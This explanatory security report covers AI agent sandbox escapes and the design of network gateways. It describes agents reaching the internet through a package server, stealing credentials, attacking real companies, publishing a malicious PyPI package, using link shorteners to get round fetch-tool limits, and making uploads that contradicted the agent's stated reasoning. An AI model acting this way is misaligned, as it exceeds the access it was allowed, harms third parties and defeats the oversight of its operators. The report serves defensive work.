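Even after the decisive alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from a cloud service that OpenAI used to store them, including credentials for the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Closing the exits to the internet at 12:03 might not have prevented this, because the agents were already moving between OpenAI's own systems. An operator who relies on a chokepoint also has to limit which internal services an agent can reach.

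### OpenAI's remedies

On July 20, OpenAI blocked the package server and, at first, denied the research environment all outbound access. It later removed the server from that environment, and it now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines.

For the longer term, OpenAI is adding a second, independent layer of network isolation. One layer surrounds each sandbox and the other operates in the wider computing cluster, so a flaw in one shouldn't be enough to let an agent out. The second layer wouldn't have helped on July 9 if both layers had allowed traffic to the package server, because the existing controls had already blocked the direct connection. It therefore also has to restrict supporting services such as the package server. OpenAI says it is limiting these alternative paths and isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain.

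One such service is a web cache. High-risk runs can't have internet access, even indirectly, but some may use the cache for specific purposes. Other research runs may have the cache fetch live pages if OpenAI approves it case by case. A live fetch sends something outside, which a service doesn't have to do when it returns only stored copies. Given what agents did through the earlier cache in May, the new one should be tested at least as thoroughly as the package server should have been.

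OpenAI is also trying to stop agents from changing their own network limits. On July 19, agents used stolen credentials to open new entry points into OpenAI's cloud network, potentially exposing part of it to the internet. The company plans to check continuously for such changes, use its own models to search for weaknesses, and build a tool that can stop a whole class of tests at once. The plan is sensible, but OpenAI was still carrying out much of it when it published its account, and it gave no results from testing the new design.

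### Anthropic's open test environment

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, the test machines were connected to the internet, so Claude models didn't have to break out of anything. Claude's instructions said the machines had no internet access, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left them connected.

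In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

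The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. Neither had Anthropic or Irregular, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old transcripts. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped. Trying to reach a forbidden site, as INNOQ's developer did, would probably have exposed the mistake in seconds.

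A proxy with default deny would probably have stopped the attacks on the two companies, since nobody would have put those companies on an allowlist. The PyPI case is less clear, because most allowlists for coding agents include registries. A proxy that checked only hostnames might have let Claude upload the package. But Claude first needed an email account to register with PyPI, and it tried hard to get one, even looking for money to pay for a phone number. An allowlist without email providers would probably have stopped it at that step.

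Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for cybersecurity tests require a sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this setup before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision. The instructions should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it can't.

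These rules fit Anthropic's failure better than OpenAI's. A quick connection test finds a route that somebody left open, but OpenAI's sandbox blocked direct connections, so it would have passed. The supervised escape attempt comes closer to what OpenAI needed, but it would have to include every service the agent could reach, and a model might still miss a flaw that others later found over thousands of runs.

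Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did for such tests, and has since changed that practice. Like the models in Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents, this one ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so nine in 43 is not a rate to expect from an ordinary coding agent.

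### Workarounds in a fetch tool

Anthropic's October 9 report describes less serious behavior, but in a setting closer to ordinary use. It covers a wider range of evaluations, some of which deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's internal use of Claude. According to Anthropic, in one group of cases Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In another, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.

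The fetch tool was a kind of chokepoint because it controlled which requests were carried out. Claude got past the tool's limits through outside services it found, much as OpenAI's agents had used the package server. Restricting the tool to listed sites would probably have blocked those services, but an agent doing open-ended research often needs sites that nobody thought to list.

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but the tools still have to catch workarounds Anthropic hasn't seen. Cutting off access is safer in the meantime, though it prevents the company from testing how Claude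 behaves on the live web.

### Addresses that Qwen models invented

The best-documented report of Qwen3.8 agents contacting invented addresses is of a blocked upload at Cohere, which published the record of the run on October 26. The company had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it wouldn't use any tools. It then examined the machine and tried to upload a file to Alibaba's cloud storage in Beijing.

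Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the same prompt produced a normal answer when Cohere reran the test. At that rate, a service whose agents take 10 million turns a week could see up to 100 such calls in that time. Cohere also gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these attempts, the model tried to contact the internal service that issues temporary credentials on cloud computers. V7's proxy blocks that service.

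Some users have seen much more of this behavior. InsiderLLM cites one who counted 16 requests to invented Alibaba addresses in a single session with another Qwen3.8 model. The developer of the plugin that blocks these addresses recorded 367 attempts. These users ran modified copies of the models on their own computers, often for different kinds of work, so their counts aren't directly comparable to Cohere's rate.

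Cohere couldn't determine whether the behavior was deliberate or left over from training. The invented addresses resemble records from an agent's tools, so the models may have learned them from Alibaba's transcripts. Cohere sells competing models and used its post to promote them, but outsiders can check its evidence. Alibaba hadn't commented by October 27, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026).

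An operator doesn't need to settle this question, because default deny will usually block the requests either way. In the Cohere case, the model's reasoning gave no warning that a request was coming, which is a reason to record network traffic as well as reasoning.

### How far to trust the case reports

Companies wrote most of these accounts about their own failures. They have the best access to the evidence, but they also have legal and commercial reasons to present it favorably, and they can make honest mistakes. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had kept saying it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased and its behavior reckless, and that the company had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Anthropic still thinks none of the four incidents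 would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended.

Outside review has covered only part of the OpenAI case. METR, which took no payment, investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together between July 7 and 13. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the full extent of the breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and remedies. The security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI had hired as an adviser, helped validate key findings. The account of how the package server failed therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

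Anthropic has given METR broader access for its review of the Claude incidents, including transcripts from outside the incident period and interviews in which employees may share confidential information.

The severe cases also came from an unusual setting, where the companies were testing how well models could attack computers. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its coding agent's standard instructions and software could cut attempts to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the rate in its research setup. So most companies' agents are probably much less likely to attack the company's package server, though an attacker who hijacked an agent might direct it to do so.

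Nobody knows how many escapes have gone unreported. In September, an outside group reported that agents on a web research task had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board, with about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These agents already had web access, so they didn't need to get past a network limit to post there.

Successful blocks are even less likely to become public, because a company that stops an agent at the proxy has little to announce. The refusal on July 9 is on record largely because the same agent then got out another way. None of these accounts gives the number of attempts that network limits stopped, so nobody can calculate how often the limits fail.

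## Attacks on gateways, and whether one exit is safer than several

Outsiders have good reasons to attack a gateway, even if they have no interest in the agents behind it. A gateway can bring together five things that would otherwise be spread across many machines.

| What the gateway has | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|
| Credentials | Use every service the agents can use |
| Readable traffic | Collect prompts, documents and customer records as they pass |
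| The log | Hide the break-in, or study what each agent does |
| The power to alter messages | Change a tool's result and so influence every agent that reads it |
| Control over availability | Stop all the agents at once |

A simple proxy that only checks hostnames, without TLS interception or stored keys, offers an intruder much less.

### Two compromises of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs call models from many providers through one interface, so it often handles the API keys for all of them. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026.

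On March 24, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these were available for about 40 minutes and contained code that collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996 downloads. It also found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version, so some developers may have installed one without knowing they used LiteLLM.

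The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM's build system did not pin Trivy to a specific version, so it installed a compromised one. Because every step of the build shared one environment, the scanner could read the long-lived credentials for publishing new releases, which it did not need.

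In February, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw had stolen an access token from Trivy, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials but didn't shut out the intruder completely, and a criminal group used the remaining access three weeks later.

Headlines have exaggerated LiteLLM's part in what followed. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) takes that figure from an estimate by the security company CloudSEK. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of the organizations and found that 95% had been exposed before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared, which suggests that the exposure came through Trivy. Both companies warn that the figures show possible exposure, not confirmed theft. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports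 that Mercor, a recruiting company, confirmed an incident tied to the packages but did not confirm whether anyone had taken its data.

The March attack also did not affect gateways that ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the software, because the image fixed the version of everything it installed. In October, attackers compromised the images too. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's own release pipeline published a malicious version to PyPI and the company's container registries on October 21.

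The cause was a key that LiteLLM had accidentally made public in May. Staff noticed the mistake and removed the file but never revoked the key, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. An attacker used the key to reach an internal tool for running AI agents and found a token there that gave control of all LiteLLM's code repositories. The package was on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Within four and a half hours of the package's release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

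After March, LiteLLM had begun separating the stages of its build system and moving to short-lived publishing credentials. These were sensible responses to the first attack, but they didn't deal with an exposed key that nobody had revoked.

Gateways can also have security flaws. In July 2025, JFrog, which makes the package server that OpenAI's agents got through, disclosed a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a proxy that connects agent software to MCP servers on other machines. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. People had downloaded mcp-remote more than 437,000 times by then. A few weeks earlier, Oligo Security had reported a flaw with similar consequences in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, which includes a proxy. Both projects released fixes.

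### The record of firewalls and VPNs

Agent gateways are too new for good statistics, but companies have long used other devices to control what enters and leaves their networks, such as firewalls and the VPN servers that let staff connect from outside.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Where investigators knew what had been attacked, 5% of breaches involved network devices, up from 1.5% a year earlier. The previous edition reported 0.3%, but Verizon has since changed how it classifies some cases, so 1.5% is the fairer comparison. A figure of 22% also circulates, but ASIS International reported that it comes from the 2025 edition and describes only the targets of attacks that exploited software flaws.

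Such attacks are now the most common way in, accounting for 31% of breaches in Verizon's data. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be under attack, and took a median of 43 days to do so. Even prompt patching isn't always enough. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, based on the security company's own investigations, estimates that attackers in 2025 began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before a fix came out.

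According to Mandiant, intruders like devices that inspect traffic because they give a view of everything passing through, often can't run ordinary security software, and keep few records. One espionage group used the built-in recording functions of network devices to copy live traffic, including passwords. Another took credentials from a VPN device's settings and used them to move further into the network. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that one type of malware found on such devices went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

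Pat Opet, who runs security at JPMorganChase, has called these devices "our greatest weakness" and said that half of the critical flaws the bank dealt with in a year were on them. The quotation comes from Eclypsium, which sells security for such devices, though Verizon's and Mandiant's findings are consistent with it. But the three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were all in business software running on web servers.

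A VPN server has to accept connections from the internet, but an agent gateway can usually refuse them and serve only the company's own agents, which should make it easier to protect in that respect. Attackers then have to hijack an agent, compromise a service that the gateway contacts, or tamper with the gateway's software before the operator installs it, as they did with LiteLLM. But the gateway is also a more valuable target, because it may hold credentials for dozens of services.

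### When a shared proxy stops

A gateway can also fail without an attack. Cloudflare runs proxies in front of a large share of websites. At about 11:20 UTC on November 18, 2025, many of those sites began showing errors. According to Cloudflare, a change to a database had doubled the size of a file used to recognize automated visitors. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine on the network, where it exceeded a size limit and crashed the proxy software. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was back to normal by 17:06.

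Cloudflare's many machines, spread across many countries, failed together because they all received the same file. Most customers also couldn't log in to the control panel to change their settings, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that had failed. An operator should therefore be able to reach an agent gateway's controls without going through the gateway.

Spare copies of a gateway do protect against simpler faults, but they also make theft more likely. If one copy is down 2% of the time and a second fails independently, both are down only 0.04% of the time. But each copy needs the same credentials, so if each has a 2% chance of being broken into, there is almost a 4% chance that an intruder steals them all.

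### One exit or twenty

Suppose a company's agents use 200 credentials, and the company can put them all behind one exit or put ten behind each of twenty exits. Assume each exit has a 2% chance per year of a break-in that exposes all the credentials behind it, and that the break-ins are independent.

The expected loss is four credentials a year with either one exit (0.02 × 200) or twenty (20 × 0.02 × 10). A single exit has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, which would expose all the credentials. With twenty exits, the chance of at least one break-in is about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰), but each break-in exposes only a twentieth of them.

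| Arrangement | Chance of any break-in | Chance of losing everything | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exit, 2% risk | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Twenty independent exits, 2% risk each | 33% | Practically zero | 2% |
| Twenty exits, with half of each one's risk shared | 19% | 1% | 2% |
| One well-protected exit, 0.5% risk | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Twenty neglected exits, 5% risk each | 64% | Practically zero | 5% |

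These rates are invented. The Verizon and Mandiant figures are shares of known breaches and don't measure how likely a particular device is to fail in a year.

The choice depends partly on whether losing all 200 keys is more than twenty times as bad as losing ten, which it may well be. Staff might replace ten keys in an afternoon, but replacing 200 could stop every agent for days while the intruder uses the keys they haven't replaced yet. Suppose losing one exit's ten keys counts as a loss of 1 and losing all 200 counts as 100. The expected loss per year is then 0.4 with twenty exits (20 × 0.02 × 1) and 2 with a single exit (0.02 × 100). The single exit would have to cut its risk from 2% to 0.4% to match the twenty.

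Sometimes the first break-in does most of the harm. If every exit handles patients' records, even a small breach may bring an investigation and lasting distrust, and a 2% chance of that with one exit is far better than a 33% chance with twenty. Splitting also fails if all twenty exits hold the same valuable password, such as the one to the customer database, because the chance of its exposure rises from 2% to 33%.

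The company can probably make one exit safer than each of the twenty would be, because a team with 100 hours a month for maintenance could spend all of them on one exit but only five on each of twenty. Verizon's figures on unfixed flaws suggest that many organizations already have more to patch than they can manage. But an exit that holds every credential is worth more effort to an attacker, which could cancel out some of the improvement.

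A company could save work by running identical software on all twenty exits and updating it automatically, but one malicious update could then reach every exit, as the third row of the table assumes. Twenty copies of LiteLLM that each installed the latest version on the afternoon of October 21 might all have received the same malware. The company would have to maintain the extra exits without getting much of the protection that separating them was supposed to provide.

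### Two layers in a row

Exits side by side give an attacker more ways in. Layers in a row give the attacker more to get through, as when traffic has to pass a tool gateway and then a network proxy. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If each layer fails 2% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). If the second layer instead fails in half the cases where the first does, both fail 1% of the time (0.02 × 0.5), which is half the risk of a single layer but 25 times the risk of two independent ones.

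The LiteLLM compromises show how failures can be linked. In March, the scanner meant as a safeguard ran in the same environment as the publishing credentials, so compromising it let attackers compromise the release too. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that in October, attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Requiring a second person's approval adds little protection if the same attacker can get both people's tokens.

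Two layers can also share a software library, an administrator's account or an update system. If both use the same language model to judge requests, text that fools one will probably fool the other. An operator can look for shared dependencies by listing everything that could change or switch off each layer, then checking for items on both lists. Using products from different companies doesn't help much if one administrator's password controls both.

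A second layer also adds protection only for what both layers guard. If an outer proxy stores all the keys, an intruder who takes it over gets them, however secure the inner gateway is.

### The arguments for and against centralizing

In *Three Key Operational Patterns You Need to Prevent MCP Horror Stories* (2026), Cecilia Liu, a product manager at Docker, argues for a single control point with two stories from companies using MCP. In one, an engineer installs an MCP server found through a web search, without asking anyone. Three weeks later, the security team discovers that code and keys have leaked, and no log shows when or how. A gateway with a catalog of approved servers would have blocked that server, as long as the engineer had no other way to reach it.

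In the second story, a developer asks an agent to clean up a code repository through an approved GitHub connection. The agent merges unfinished changes, closes issues and deletes branches, including one that had never been backed up. Every action was permitted, so Liu recommends a sandbox as well as a gateway, and argues that an agent can't get around limits set by the operating system.

That last claim is too strong, since an OpenAI agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox in July. A sandbox also wouldn't have prevented all the damage in the second story. It could have protected files on the developer's computer, but the agent closed issues on GitHub's servers, and only GitHub's permissions or a rule at the gateway could have stopped that. Docker makes both sandboxes and gateways, so it has a commercial interest in the advice. Still, the first story describes a real advantage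 of a gateway, since the security team doesn't have to find out about each new tool by accident.

Security Boulevard's case against MCP gateways compares them to older networks that had strong outer defenses but trusted anyone who got past them. The article also warns that partial coverage can be worse than none, because the operator believes the gateway is checking traffic that goes around it. This is a good reason to block the other routes and test that they are closed, but a weaker reason to give up the gateway, because removing it would end the checks it does perform along with the false confidence.

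Both sides favor setting the rules centrally. Security Boulevard recommends a central registry of approved MCP servers, which does much the same job as Liu's catalog, along with runtime hooks that teams configure in one place. The two sides disagree mainly about where to enforce the rules, and a company can enforce them in more than one place.

### Designs in between

One option is for a central team to write the rules and for each exit to enforce its own copy, holding only the credentials its agents need. An intruder at one exit then gets only that exit's credentials, and the team still maintains only one set of rules. The main risk is then in the system that distributes the rules, because a mistake or an intruder there could affect every exit, as Cloudflare's faulty file did. The team could limit the damage by sending each change to one exit first, and to the others only after it has worked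 for a while.

The same caution applies to software updates. Dholakia and Jaff planned a waiting period before LiteLLM adopts new versions of the packages it uses. A company that waited a day before installing new LiteLLM releases would have avoided all three malicious ones, which were on PyPI for only about 40 minutes in March and two hours in October. But waiting delays security fixes, and attackers often exploit flaws before a fix exists. A reasonable compromise is to delay routine updates and let a person approve urgent fixes after checking where they came from.

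Another option is to separate gateways by risk. Instead of twenty equal exits, a company might have three: one for agents that only read public websites, one for coding agents, and one for agents that can make payments. The payment gateway would hold few keys, permit few destinations and receive most of the security team's attention. This is probably better than an equal split, because the company can protect the most dangerous credentials well without maintaining twenty systems. The company also has to stop agents from passing work or messages between groups through another shared service, as OpenAI's agents did through the package server. Otherwise an agent that can only read websites could ask one that can make payments to act for it.

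The operator can also keep the log on a separate machine, as Schneier and Kelsey advised, so that an intruder at the gateway can't rewrite it. The gateway's administrators shouldn't be able to delete entries from it either. Mandiant recommends keeping records of administrators' activity for at least a year and other security events for at least 90 days. A gateway that guards valuable credentials needs a longer record, because a year of logs would have been slightly too short to show how the intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days first got in.

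Finally, the operator can store credentials in a separate vault and give the gateway only short-lived copies. An intruder in the gateway can still request credentials, but the vault records each request and the copies soon expire. In the October attack, a key that lasted one hour would often have expired before the attacker tried it, though an attacker who expected this could move faster. The vault also becomes a valuable target, as OpenAI's store of secrets did in July. But a vault can be much simpler than a gateway because it doesn't have to interpret web pages or tool results, which brings it closer to Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to analyze.

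Wirken, an open-source gateway between agents and messaging apps such as Slack and WhatsApp, combines several of these ideas. It runs each messaging channel as a separate process with only that channel's credentials (Pogorelec 2026, *Wirken*). An encrypted vault holds the credentials, so neither the agent nor the model handles them. Wirken writes every action to a signed, hash-chained log before carrying it out, and does not run shell commands if its sandbox is unavailable.

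The separation is incomplete, though. The agents share memory with the gateway, so a flaw in the gateway could affect more than one of them. MCP servers and the software that calls the model make their own outside connections, bypassing the gateway's controls. The log is safe only if its key is kept off the machine, because an intruder with the same user account could otherwise rewrite both the log and the key. In a shared channel, one person's approval for some kinds of action also covers everyone else until it expires. An operator could fix some of this by putting Wirken behind a default-deny proxy and copying its log to another machine, with both the proxy and that machine under a different administrator's control.
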